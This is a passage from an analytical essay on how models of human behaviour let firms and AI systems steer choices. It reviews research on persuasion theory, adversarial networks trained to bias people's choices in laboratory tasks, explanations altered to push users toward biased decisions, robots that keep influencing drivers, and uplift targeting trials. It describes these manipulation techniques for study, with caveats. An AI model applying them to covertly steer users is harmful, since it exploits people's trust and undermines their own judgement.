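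A mistake about how many defendants are guilty can do the same damage. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who doesn't know this rate and a judge who does. If the prosecutor designs an investigation for a guilt rate of 30% but the true rate is 25%, a result pointing to guilt raises the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty to only 0.44. The judge needs a belief of at least 0.5 to convict, so she never does.

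*Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) notes that the standard theory assumes that the persuader knows the other side's preferences perfectly, although in almost all its applications the persuader may not. But a persuader who knows how large the uncertainty is can allow for it. A prosecutor who is sure only that t lies between 0.49 and 0.51 can design for 0.51 and still win 58.8% of cases. In *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026) prove that in almost all problems with finitely many facts and choices, a cautious persuader with a very small uncertainty about the other side's preferences does almost as well as one who knows them exactly.

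Their counterexample is a job candidate who chooses which referees a recruiter will hear from. The candidate values a long-term contract at 1, a short-term one at 0.1 and a rejection at 0, and has an even chance of being qualified. The recruiter is almost indifferent between the two contracts for a qualified candidate. If he is exactly indifferent and breaks the tie in her favor, full disclosure earns her 0.5 on average. If he even slightly prefers the short-term contract, he never offers the long-term one, and no choice of referees earns her more than 0.1. Unless she knows his preferences precisely, she can't tell which of these cases she is in.

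The judge can also protect herself by getting a second opinion. In the original example, when the investigation points to guilt, she is exactly balanced between convicting and acquitting, so even a little more information is useful to her. Suppose she consults an independent expert who is right only 60% of the time. The expert will disagree in half of the 60 cases, and she will acquit in those, leaving 30 convictions. A prosecutor who expected the second opinion could make the evidence strong enough to raise her belief in guilt to 0.6, so that she would convict even if the expert disagreed. He would then win 50 convictions. *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (2026) gives a general model of persuaders who plan for people who may verify a message or consult another expert.

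The ceiling applies to any exchange of information with a rational listener. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader who could lie or hold things back would do no better, since the listener would allow for it. But their analysis excludes payments and threats, which change what the listener wants to do. It also excludes mistakes in reasoning. For example, a judge who believed every accusation would convict all 100 defendants. A model that reveals such mistakes could help a persuader more than a perfect model of someone who reasons well.

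### Reach and the freedom to leave

The prosecutor has the judge's attention, and she can't take her cases to another prosecutor. Companies differ in how many people they deal with and in how easily those people can go elsewhere. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of influence that takes account of both. The name comes from performative prediction, in which acting on a forecast changes the thing it was forecasting. A firm's *performative power* is

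P = the largest value, over all actions f open to the firm, of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is what user u does now, z_f(u) is what the user would do if the firm took action f, dist measures the difference between the two, and E is the expected value. For a video platform, z might be the hours a viewer spends each week on political videos, and f a change to the recommendations. If a change made half the viewers watch an hour more and the other half an hour less, the average would stay the same, but P would be at least one hour. So P measures how much the firm can change people's behaviour, without reference to any target. P is also an upper limit on steering, since the firm can't move average viewing by more than P in either direction.

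Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm that allows for its own effect on people can reduce its losses by at most 4LP compared with a firm that only learns from existing data, where L is how sharply the losses change as behaviour changes. If P is close to zero, a better model can help the firm only by letting it predict what people will do and prepare for it.

A firm's power over people depends on what they would lose by leaving. In one model, users change their behaviour to get a favourable decision from a firm, as when video makers adapt their videos to a platform's recommendation system. If a recommendation is worth $100 to a video maker and the best alternative is worth $70, the video maker will spend at most $30 on adapting. If the alternative becomes worth $100 too, the platform's power disappears. In a simple version with two competing firms that offer identical services, neither has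 any power once both have settled on their best strategies.

Few real services are identical, and people usually lose something by leaving one. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) points out that people who have built long-term habits around one AI model may not have a workable alternative even when other models exist. It also matters whether they can carry over their established ways of working.

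In Hardt and colleagues' model, personalisation increases a monopoly's power. If a video platform sets a single standard for recommendations, only the video makers who are close enough to meet it will change their videos. A platform that could set a separate standard for each maker could demand as much change as each would accept.

Competition may reverse this. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) models several AI providers that each want to steer users towards actions that suit the provider. For example, a drug company might offer doctors a diagnostic system that favours its own products. Each user picks the provider that is most useful to them. The main result requires that what each user wants is roughly a weighted mix, with no negative weights, of what the different providers want from that user. If providers can also personalise,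 every user does nearly as well as they would with a provider that wanted exactly what they want and knew what all the providers know in common. If every provider must treat all users alike, it can happen that no user learns anything useful. The result assumes that users can tell which provider serves them best and are free to switch, so it doesn't cover people who are locked in.

Reach enters as a multiplier. In the selection example, raising ρ from 0.2 to 0.8 wins over about 5,500 more people if the campaign reaches 400,000, and about 55 if it reaches 4,000. *Performative Prediction* (2023) applies the same reasoning to Google and a website that compares prices. In online experiments, consistently ranking a top search result lower diverted as much as 66% of its clicks. Suppose that Google supplies 80% of the site's visitors from search engines, that 70% of those come while the site is among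 the top two results, and that the effect is a fifth smaller than 66% to allow for the second position. Google could then influence

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 30%

of the site's search traffic. The shares are partly hypothetical, but they show why a large effect on each visitor isn't enough without a large share of visitors, and the reverse.

This kind of influence requires hardly any model of the people being influenced. In search advertising, Hardt and colleagues cite an estimate that moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first adds 0.0048 clicks per showing, an increase of 21%. A search company can make that swap without knowing anything about the person searching. But performative power depends on the best action open to a firm. A firm with thousands of possible actions may not know which one is best, and a better model helps it find out.

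### A checklist of conditions

Whether an improvement in a model of people leads to more steering depends on seven conditions.

| Condition | A better model adds little influence if ... |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of effects | it improves only forecasts of what people do when left alone |
| Actions that matter | nothing the system can do would move people, or they are already at the ceiling |
| Varied effects | all the actions work about equally well |
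| Feedback | results come late, or nobody can tell which action caused them |
| Reach | the system deals with few of the people concerned, or they can easily leave |
| Limited adaptation | people notice the attempt and change how they respond |
| An objective that influence serves | the system gains nothing when people change what they do |

Feedback matters less when a system already has information about the effects of its actions from another source, such as published trials. When a system does rely on feedback, its own success can make that feedback misleading. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospitals that predict which patients will soon have to return and give extra care to those at high risk. If the care works, the patients stay at home and the predictions look wrong. A hospital that retrained its model on these patients' records could conclude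 that they had been at low risk all along, and withdraw the care that kept them well.

Patients may also adapt, like the shoppers who abandon full baskets to get a discount. Fybish and Susnjak point out that patients who know high-risk patients get more follow-up may exaggerate their symptoms or how little support they have at home.

The condition about objectives is easier to meet than it looks, because even a firm that wants only accurate forecasts can benefit from influence. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a video platform that rewards video makers for being consistent. This makes their audiences easier to predict, so the platform's forecasts improve even though it understands people no better than before.

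## Laboratory experiments that used a model of choice to steer choices

A laboratory task can meet almost all of these conditions. The experimenter decides what happens after each choice and sees the result immediately, and the participants have agreed to stay to the end. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) used three such tasks to test whether a model that forecasts people's choices could help a machine steer those choices.

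They began by fitting a recurrent neural network to records of people doing the task. A network of this kind keeps an internal state x, a short list of numbers that changes after every event, so its forecast can depend on everything that has happened to the person so far:

xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁, previous choice, previous reward, what is now on the screen)

The network uses xₜ to calculate the probability of each possible next choice. Dezfouli and colleagues adjusted it to give high probabilities to the choices people had made. They then stopped adjusting the network and trained a second program, the adversary, to play against it. The adversary learned by trial and error, scoring points whenever the network did what the researchers wanted. Finally, they used the trained adversary on new people.

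The model that predicted people's choices was useful mainly for training the adversary. It gave the quick feedback that trial-and-error learning needs, so the adversary's training was complete before it interacted with any people. For the choice task, Dezfouli and colleagues ran up to 900,000 training steps, far more than they could have run with human participants.

### Twenty-five rewards on each side

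In the choice task, each person picked one of two squares 100 times. A smiley face meant the choice had earned one cent, and a sad face meant it hadn't. Before each choice, the adversary set whether each square would pay. Its goal was to make people prefer one square, the target, but it had to place exactly 25 rewards on each.

Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the network to 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target 70% of the time. The two squares had equal rewards, so one might have expected 50%. The adversary reached 76.4% in simulations against the network itself.

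The rule limited how many rewards the adversary could offer, but not how many of them people found. In the simulations, the adversary placed many rewards on the target at first. Once the network had settled on the target, the adversary placed rewards on the other square, where the network missed them. If the network tried the other square and found nothing, it tended to return to the target on the next turn, and the adversary then put a reward on the square it had just left. Both squares received 25 rewards in total.

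Hiding a reward requires only a prediction of what the person will choose next, so in this task ordinary forecasting is enough to influence choices. Working out how few rewards will keep someone choosing the target requires predicting how rewards affect their choices. The network could learn these effects because, unlike the sales records in the advertising example, its data came from experiments in which researchers had set the rewards.

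In the second task, people saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for the common ones but not for the rare ones, which made up a tenth of the total. The adversary could choose only when the rare shapes appeared, and it worked in an *open loop*, meaning that it followed a plan without seeing how the person responded. In the choice task it had worked in a *closed loop*, adjusting to each choice. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the network to 770 people who saw the shapes in random order, and then tested the adversary on 139 others, who made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw a random order. The adversary had moved more of the rare shapes towards the end, where people in the original data made more mistakes.

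The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, an investor receives 20 units of money and sends some to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to return. People played the investor, and an adversary played the trustee. Dezfouli and colleagues first fitted a network to the choices of 232 people who had received random repayments. They then trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible.

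Both adversaries worked on new people. The selfish adversary earned more than the fair adversary or random repayments, and the fair adversary left the smallest gap between the players. The selfish adversary repaid a lot early on, cut repayments sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. The fair adversary also had to build trust, because it could equalize earnings only if the investor sent enough. An investor who sends 4 units keeps 16 while the trustee has 12, so no repayment can make them equal. If the investor sends 10, the trustee has 30, and returning 10 leaves each player with 20. The same model of investors served both aims, which is consistent with Richens and colleagues' claim about accurate models and arbitrary objectives.

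### When the model describes the wrong learner

To see how much the adversary depended on its model, Dezfouli and colleagues also built one for a different kind of learner. *Q-learning* is a standard account of learning from rewards. The learner keeps an estimate of what each option pays, usually picks the option with the higher estimate, and corrects the estimate after each result:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

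where α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast it learns. An adversary trained for Q-learners got them to choose the target 73.4% of the time. Against the network fitted to humans, the same adversary managed only 58.1%, compared with 76.4% for the adversary built for that network. The reverse swap failed too, since the adversary built for humans got 55.2% from the model of Q-learners.

With the wrong model, about 70% of the shift away from an even split disappeared. Both swaps were tested only in simulation, so nobody knows how well the mismatched adversary would have steered real people. The simulation also favoured the successful adversary, because it had trained on the same network that stood in for humans. It did not have that advantage with real people, who made the choice it was steering them toward 70% of the time.

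The model can also be wrong about situations that no one in the data encountered, where little evidence supports its forecasts. An adversary may end up choosing such situations because it searches for whatever makes the network respond as desired. In the task with rare shapes, people made more mistakes late in the session, so a naive optimiser might put all the rare shapes at the end. Dezfouli and colleagues point out that this would probably backfire, because people would need to stay alert for only a short stretch.

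Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan used small networks to limit the problem. *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* lists ten units for the choice task, eight for the shapes and three for the trust game. As a remedy, the researchers suggest trying the plan on people, refitting the network to what they do, and repeating. They conjecture that this would often converge on a plan that works.

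The drop from 76.4% in simulation to 70% with people may simply reflect a difference between the people tested and those whose data were used to fit the model, a possibility Dezfouli and colleagues mention. Some drop was likely anyway, because a strategy chosen for its high score in simulation usually does worse in practice, as does the advertisement with the highest forecast.

### The model and the feedback

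The choice task came from a public contest. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) invited researchers to submit ways of allocating the 25 rewards on each side, and promised to test them on people. They wanted to know whether mathematical models of choice would beat rules of thumb from psychology. Entrants could submit a fixed schedule or a program that adjusted to each choice. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible fixed schedules, too many to test on people, but someone with a good model can search for the best one on a computer.

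Their announcement included simulations that separate the model's contribution from that of the feedback. The simulated learner always used Q-learning. The designer assumed either Q-learning or a rival theory, CATIE, which was the wrong model for this learner. The table gives the share of target choices.

| Designer's model | Fixed schedule | Adjusts to each choice |
|---|---|---|
| Right (Q-learning) | 64% | 70% |
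| Wrong (CATIE) | 53% | 52% |

A rule of thumb that needs no mathematical model, putting all the target's rewards first and all the others last, produced 55%. A fixed schedule built on the wrong model did slightly worse. Feedback on every choice added six percentage points when the model was right and nothing when it was wrong.

*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the contest's winning algorithm, RaCaS (Regularity as Carrot and Stick). In place of a mathematical model, its designers used a hunch that people like to find a pattern and dislike losing one. At first, every second click on the target was rewarded, then every third, every fourth and every fifth, before the gaps shortened again towards the end. If the person tried the other side, the pattern stopped, and it resumed only when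 they had committed to the target again. RaCaS placed rewards on the other side when the person was about to collect one from the target, and left the rest of that side's rewards for the final trials.

The idea came from watching colleagues try early fixed schedules. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the designers, reports that these colleagues kept saying they had figured out the logic. It also mentions that the team refined the algorithm through internal tests, so the idea had some informal trial and error behind it.

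The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people. The 262 who faced one of two nearly identical versions of RaCaS chose the target 69.8% of the time. Both versions beat every other entry, including others that adjusted to people's choices, and beat the best fixed schedule by about five percentage points. The people who faced RaCaS were trying to earn money, but they collected about 25 rewards each, no more than they would have got by choosing at random. People who faced the other entries averaged more than 28.

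It is less clear that the pattern itself attracted people. Because RaCaS hid so many of the other side's rewards, people who tried that side found fewer rewards per click. Someone who ignored the pattern and preferred whichever side had rewarded them more often would also have drifted towards the target. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report some behaviour that models based only on rewards don't explain, but they also say they can't separate a taste for predictability from a sense of control or a dislike of risk. Isolating the pattern's effect would require comparing RaCaS with an algorithm that hides rewards equally well but gives rewards at irregular intervals.

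With real people, RaCaS did nearly six percentage points better than the team's best fixed schedule, which got about 64%. Feedback produced a similar gain in the simulations. But the fixed schedule relied on early rewards, while RaCaS relied on an unfolding pattern, so the designers had changed their strategy as well as adding feedback.

RaCaS and the neural adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues got almost the same result in the same task, 69.8% and 70%. They were tested on different groups of people, so the comparison is indirect, but the fitted network had no visible advantage over a good hunch, except that nobody needed to have the hunch. These experiments don't show whether a more accurate network would have steered people further, which is the most important question for conversion. Researchers could find out by fitting networks to data from, say, 50, 200 and 484 people, training an adversary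 on each network, and testing all three adversaries on new participants.

### The limits of a two-button task

Small tasks like this are good for establishing causes because researchers can randomly assign people to schedules. They can also swap the model or remove the feedback while keeping everything else the same, which is hard to do in a shop or an election.

The effect may be smaller outside the laboratory. Participants had no prior preference for either square, and each reward was worth only a cent, so the adversary had little to overcome. A voter choosing between parties, or a patient choosing between treatments, already has reasons for preferring one before a system tries to influence the choice. The participants also had no other source of information. Hiding rewards would have been much less effective if they could have asked a friend which square paid or seen a count of the rewards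 they had missed. The session ended after 100 choices, which gave them little time to realise that the payments depended on what they did.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues accept that their effect may shrink outside the laboratory, as many published effects of nudges have. They argue that 69.8% is a lower bound, because they chose several of the algorithm's settings arbitrarily and could improve them. That is plausible for this task, but it isn't evidence of how far anyone could move a decision that people care about.

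### Explanations chosen for their effect

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, studied decisions closer to those people make at work. People judged cases with the help of an AI system, which recommended an answer and explained it with scores showing how strongly each feature of the case counted for or against an answer. The four tasks were to decide whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was biased, and whether a text was toxic.

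Li and Yin first collected decisions from 272 people. Some saw explanations from two standard methods, LIME and SHAP, and others saw versions in which the researchers had randomly hidden or exaggerated some scores. A small neural network then learned to forecast a person's decision from the case x, the AI's recommendation y and the explanation e. It was right 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the task. For each new case, Li and Yin searched for

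the e that makes H(x, y, e) most likely to be the target decision

where H is the network's forecast. The scores still had to add up to support the AI's recommendation, which never changed, so the people who saw the new explanations got the same advice as everyone else.

In the harmful version, the explanations pushed people toward discriminatory decisions, such as judging that men earned more than $50,000 and women less. For each of the four tasks, Li and Yin measured the gap between groups in each of two kinds of error, which gave eight comparisons with the standard explanations. Three showed clearly more unfair decisions and a fourth was borderline. Each of these four results came from a different task.

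The helpful version steered people towards the answer that another model rated most likely to be correct, after combining the AI's recommendation with people's independent judgements. Accuracy rose in three of the four tasks. The exception was toxic text, where people were already right more than 80% of the time. Part of the improvement came from steering people towards a better answer, so it doesn't measure the effect of the altered explanations alone.

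Participants rated the altered explanations just as transparent and useful as the standard ones. Li and Yin take this to mean that people generally fail to notice anything wrong. But each participant saw only one type of explanation, so had nothing to compare it with, and rating an explanation's usefulness doesn't test whether someone can tell it was altered.

The forecasts were far from perfect, but they were good enough to change some decisions. The random changes to the scores probably helped, because they gave the network data on how people react when the explanation changes but the case doesn't. The study had no group that saw explanations altered without the network, for instance by exaggerating the scores that favour the target, so it is unclear how much of the shift required a model of people.

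### A prediction that nobody made

A machine can also influence people merely because they think it can predict them. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) turned the thought experiment Newcomb's paradox into a task with real money. Box A always contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that they would take both. The participant knows that the prediction is final and the money is already in place, but not what the prediction was.

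Taking both boxes always pays a dollar more than taking Box B alone. Yet 41% of participants in the first experiment took only Box B, compared with 26% when a random wheel had supposedly filled it. In a larger experiment, 42% to 45% took only Box B with the AI, compared with 15.3% with a random device. It made no difference whether participants talked with a chatbot that asked personal questions and claimed to know what they would do next.

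There was no real predictor, and in the first experiment the supposed AI always "predicted" that the participant would take only Box B. Participants who took only Box B got $3 when they could have had $4 by taking both boxes. If the machine had always predicted the opposite, they would have got nothing when they could have had $1. Giving up that dollar reduced average earnings across all participants by 10.7% to 42.9%, depending on the prediction.

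One defence of taking only Box B is that the choice is evidence of what the AI predicted. If the AI is right with probability q, whatever the participant does, then on this reasoning Box B alone is worth 3q dollars and both boxes are worth 1 + 3(1 − q). Box B alone is the better choice only if q is more than two thirds, but participants put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average. Those who took one box and those who took two also had similar beliefs about its accuracy, so confidence in the AI alone does not explain who took only Box B. Naito and Shirado suggest that people also differ in how closely they tie their actions to what they expect themselves to do.

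The effect weakened with experience but didn't disappear. When the machine predicted "both boxes" five times in a row, anyone who took only Box B got nothing and saw that the prediction was wrong. The share who took only Box B fell over the rounds but was still 30.6% in the last one, twice the 15.3% with the random device, although people with that device had made only one choice. The machine never changed its predictions, but because people changed their behaviour, its apparent accuracy across all participants rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, and someone judging it by its record would have concluded that it was improving.

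Human predictors can have this effect too. In three written scenarios, about a job interview, a mobile data plan and freelance work, 26.7% of answers followed the one-box pattern when an AI made the prediction, compared with 36.6% when a human expert did and 10.6% when there was no prediction. These choices were hypothetical, unlike the ones with money. An experiment can find that a system described as a good predictor strongly influences choices even when the system predicts nothing. A test of a real predictor therefore needs a comparison group that hears the same description but gets arbitrary predictions.

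### Meeting the same robot again

The people in most of these experiments had little chance to work out what the system was doing. Experiments with robots give participants that chance, because they can watch the robot's behaviour and go through the same encounter many times. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025), people drove a simulated car on roads they shared with an autonomous one. The autonomous car scored points for slowing the human down without a collision. It was programmed on the assumption that the human would always make the best response to its latest move, which usually meant giving way when it pulled in front.

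The influence faded within 12 meetings on each type of road. Forty-five online participants, who chose from a menu whether to yield or pass, passed more often by the end than at the beginning, except at the roundabout, where they rarely yielded even at the start. Ten others, who drove with a steering wheel and pedals, got further along the road by the end. Growing skill probably doesn't explain this, because they had already practised until they drove at an expert level. The team first reported this experiment in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022).

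Lucas's critique describes what went wrong. The car's model was accurate enough on the first few meetings, but it treated the driver's reaction as fixed, and drivers changed their reaction once they had learned what the car would do. Sagheb and colleagues therefore gave the robot a model with two hidden quantities. One, z, is the person's current strategy, such as driving defensively. The other, φ, governs how that strategy changes in response to the robot:

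person's action = π(situation, z)

next z = g(situation, both actions, z, φ)

Since φ can change too, the robot has to consider how a move now will affect the way the person responds many meetings later.

They tested a simplified version on a drone that repeatedly crossed the path of people carrying blocks across a room. In that version, φ is the person's idea of what the drone wants, and the drone maximises

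usual reward + λ × H(φ)

H measures how uncertain the person is about the drone's aims, and λ sets how much that uncertainty counts. The drone sometimes gave way early and sometimes only at close range. Over 25 crossings with each of 11 people, it spent less time backing away than a drone with the fixed model. But the experiment didn't include a third drone that behaved at random, so the advantage may have come from being unpredictable rather than from modelling people well.

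In the next driving experiment, twenty people encountered each of three cars 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. The first car used the fixed model, the second used the same model with random noise added to its movements, and the third used the model of adapting drivers. All three influenced people at first, but only the third still did after 30 encounters. This suggests that modelling how people adapt helps a car keep its influence more than random movements do.

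The evidence is weaker than the reported significance levels imply. The statistical tests appear to treat the 600 drives as independent, but they came from only 20 people, and drives by the same person resemble one another. All 20 people were of college age, and 16 were men.

Participants rated the third car as the hardest to predict, and said they changed their own driving more because of it. The car kept its influence even though people understood it less well, at least for 30 meetings on each road, despite Lucas's argument for openness. A commuter would meet that many cars in a morning, and nobody has tested whether drivers would learn to predict this one after a month.

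## Field experiments on whom to target

A company or public agency rarely gets 30 encounters with the same person to learn how they react. Usually it has one message and must decide who on a long list of people should get it. Uplift modelling ranks those people by how much the message would change what they do. In the four-part formula for effects, this means estimating bₚ, how easy each person is to influence.

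### From a trial to a ranking

The work starts with a randomised trial. Suppose a company phones a random half of 20,000 customers and records who renews. It then sets aside half of the customers as *held-out data*, used only to check the finished model.

The simplest way to estimate the effect on each kind of customer is to fit two forecasting models, one to the customers who got a call and one to those who didn't. For a customer with characteristics x, such as age and past spending,

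estimated effect(x) = forecast with a call(x) − forecast without a call(x)

The weakness of this method is that the estimated effect contains the errors of both forecasts. If each forecast is typically off by three percentage points and the errors are independent, the estimated effect is typically off by 4.2 points, nearly as much as the five-point average effect of the company's calls. *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (2026), a field trial of messages written by a language model, averaged the results of four methods that compare forecasts this way, to rely less on any one of them.

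A *causal forest* searches for differences in effects directly, using many causal trees. Each tree splits the customers into two groups, such as those under 40 and those over 40, choosing the split that makes the estimated effect of a call differ most between the groups. It keeps splitting the groups this way until they become too small. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2024), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, grew 3,000 trees, each from a different random sample of their data. To estimate the effect on one person, the forest gives more weight to trial participants whom the trees more often put in the same group as that person. The estimate is the weighted average outcome of the treated participants minus that of the untreated ones.

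The company can now rank its 10,000 held-out customers by the estimated effect of a call and test the ranking on the top 2,000, about half of whom got a call. If 600 of the roughly 1,000 who were called renewed, compared with 520 of the 1,000 who weren't, the call raised the renewal rate in this group by eight percentage points. Calling all 2,000 would then produce about 160 extra renewals, while calling 2,000 customers picked at random would produce about 100.

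A *Qini curve* plots the extra renewals from this calculation against the share of customers called, starting from the top of the ranking. Picking customers at random gives a straight line that ends at 500, the number of extra renewals from calling everyone. The larger the area between the curve and the line, the better the ranking. If calls drive some customers away, the curve for a good ranking rises above 500 and then falls back.

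The check needs held-out data because almost any ranking looks good on the data used to build it. If several 43-year-olds happened to renew after a call, the model will estimate that calls have a large effect on 43-year-olds, and testing that estimate on the same renewals will seem to confirm it.

### Reminders to renew student aid

Athey, Keleher and Spiess applied these methods to two trials that the nonprofit ideas42 ran with the City University of New York. The participants were community college students who had not yet renewed their applications for federal financial aid. They all got the colleges' usual emails. The treated students got extra emails and text messages during the spring, with links to the form, the opening hours of a help desk and warnings that college would probably cost more without aid.

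In 2017, the trial had 25,167 students, half of them treated, and the reminders raised the share who filed by the end of June from 37% to 43% (6.4 points). In 2018, it had 40,638 students, 86% of them treated, and they raised that share from 38% to 50% (12.1 points).

The causal forest estimated that the effect on individual students in 2017 ranged from roughly 0 to 15 points, but it exaggerated the differences between students. Across both years, when it predicted a ten-point difference in effects, the actual difference was about 5.5 to 8 points. Students who had dropped out by the time the reminders began gained less than those still enrolled, and there was no sign that the reminders discouraged anyone.

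Athey and colleagues then asked what would have happened in 2017 if the university had reminded only half of the students. They built each targeting rule on nine tenths of the data, tested it on the other tenth, and repeated this until they had covered every student.

| Who gets a reminder first | Share of the full benefit from reminding half of the students |
|---|---|
| Students picked at random | 50% |
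| Those least likely to file without a reminder | Under a third |
| Those with the largest effects according to the causal forest | 68% |
| Those with the largest effects according to a simple model built on the forecast of filing | 75% |

Reminding the half of students predicted to be least likely to file would have raised filing by about two percentage points, from 36.5% to 38.5%. Reminding everyone would have raised it by nearly seven points, after adjusting for students' characteristics. The more likely half must therefore account for about 70% of the benefit, slightly more than the causal forest achieved. So using the forecast to remind the students most likely to file would have worked well, but using it to remind the least likely would have been worse than choosing students at random.

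The forecast doesn't show whether to start with the students least likely to file or those most likely to, and it took an experiment to settle the question. Before the trial, someone could reasonably have argued that the students least likely to file had the most room to improve, or that a gentle reminder would work only on students who were already close to filing.

The ranking of the two best rules is less certain. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 60% to 77% for the causal forest and 67% to 84% for the simple model. The test also covers only other students in the same year, and the average effect nearly doubled the next year.

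### Why the simple model did well

The simple model works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A student with a 50% chance of filing has odds of 1, and a student with a 5% chance has odds of about 0.05. The model assumes that

log-odds of filing = α(x) + βt

where t is 1 for students who get reminders and 0 for the rest. α(x) comes from a forecast of what a student with characteristics x would do without reminders, and it can differ from student to student in any way. β is the same for everyone. In other words, the reminders multiply every student's odds by the same amount.

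They can still add different numbers of percentage points. If β is 0.32, the odds go up by a factor of 1.38, with the following results.

| Chance of filing without reminders | Chance with reminders | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.8% | 1.8 |
| 20% | 25.6% | 5.6 |
| 50% | 57.9% | 7.9 |
| 80% | 84.6% | 4.6 |
| 95% | 96.3% | 1.3 |

Students with a 95% chance of filing have little room to improve, while those at 5% are so far from filing that a small push rarely gets them to file. The university should therefore start with students in the middle, and a good forecast of filing is enough to find them.

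The causal forest doesn't make this assumption, so it has to estimate how effects vary among students from the trial, and effects are hard to measure. When about 40% of students file, measuring an effect with a standard error of one percentage point takes around 9,600 students, half of them treated. The 2017 trial had enough students for two or three groups of that size. Forecasting who files is much easier, because the outcome is visible for every student and the chances of filing vary a lot among students. The simple model gets the differences between students from this forecast and needs the trial mainly to estimate β.

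This is a case of conversion. Once the trial had shown how effects depend on the chance of filing, a better forecast of what students would do if left alone allowed better targeting. Athey and colleagues found some direct evidence of this when they replaced the detailed forecast of filing with a formula based on a few student characteristics, and the targeting got worse.

The simple model would do badly if students with the same chance of filing responded very differently. In simulations, Athey and colleagues varied how much effects differed between students. The simple model did well when effects varied as much as the causal forest had estimated, or half as much, but the causal forest did best when they varied three times as much. Halving the number of students helped the simple model relative to the forest. A hybrid that combined the forecast of filing with the forest's estimates, using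 weights fitted to the data, came close to the better of the two in most of these cases. With the real students, the hybrid did about as well as the simple model or slightly worse.

Targeting has little practical benefit here, since reminders cost very little and did no apparent harm. It would mainly spare some students a few unhelpful texts. It would also leave out the students least likely to file, who may need the money most. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* accepts that an agency can have good reasons to put the neediest people first, but argues that the agency should openly discuss how much effectiveness it gives up by doing so. Athey and colleagues suggest giving extra weight to gains among the students least likely to file, or designing something stronger than a reminder for them.

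### Calls that drove customers away

Because the constant shift in log-odds, β, has the same sign for everyone, the model also can't describe a message that helps some people and puts others off. Companies often send such messages when they try to keep their customers.

*The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) reports a trial with 64,147 customers of a South American mobile phone company. These customers regularly spent more than their monthly plan covered, and a plan with a higher fixed fee would have saved them money in each of the previous three months. The company phoned 54,089 of them, chosen at random, to recommend such a plan, and offered $15 of extra credit a month for three months to anyone who switched. Over the next three months, 10.0% of this group left the company, compared with 6.4% of the others. The calls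 therefore led about 1,900 more customers to leave.

Only 828 people accepted the offer, and 5.9% of them left. Comparing them with the customers who got no call would have made the campaign look effective, but probably because people who accept a new plan are more content with the company to begin with.

Ascarza and colleagues propose two explanations. The call may have overcome people's inertia and led them to consider alternatives. In support of this, 8.2% of those who turned down the offer later changed to another of the company's plans, compared with 6.5% of customers who got no call. The call may also have drawn attention to how much people had been overspending. The trial doesn't show whether those who left went to a competitor.

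The harm was greatest among customers whose usage had been falling or varied a lot from month to month. The call raised departures by 4.6 percentage points among those with falling usage and by 2.4 points among the rest. Ascarza and colleagues describe the customers who reacted worst as already more likely to leave. But without a call, 6.3% of customers with falling usage left, compared with 6.6% of the others. A company predicting who would leave without a call could therefore hardly have used falling usage to identify these customers as people it shouldn't call.

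Eva Ascarza's *Retention Futility* (2018) used data from two trials to compare targeting customers by their response to an incentive with targeting them by their risk of leaving. A membership organisation added a gift to its renewal letter, and a wireless provider texted customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up. Ascarza estimated the effects from part of each trial, then simulated choosing which of the remaining customers to target. According to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for "Retention Futility"*, targeting by response reduced the share of customers who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points more than targeting by risk. In some cases, contacting the customers at highest risk increased departures.

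Personalized advice can backfire too. *When Algorithmic Nudging Backfires* reports a trial on retirement saving with 4,322 customers. Some got advice from a machine-learning model, and others got standard advice based on customers' average past investment. The model's advice helped people with a management background but backfired for those with a computer science background. By the study's estimate, giving it only to the most receptive customers could raise contributions by up to 34%. Nobody has run a campaign targeted this way, and the difference between professions needs to be confirmed in a second trial because it was found by searching through the data from one fairly small trial.

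Such searches are safer in much larger trials. In *Do Savings Nudges Cause Borrowing?*, Medina and Pagel (2022) used an experiment with messages encouraging 3.1 million bank customers to save. They trained a model to predict the effect on each customer, then looked at the credit card holders with the largest predicted effects. The messages led these people to save 6.1% more, which they did by spending less rather than by borrowing. But some of them already had expensive credit card debt and didn't use the new savings to pay it off. The model had found people the bank could steer towards saving, even though saving was not always the best use of their money.

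### The case for forecasting outcomes

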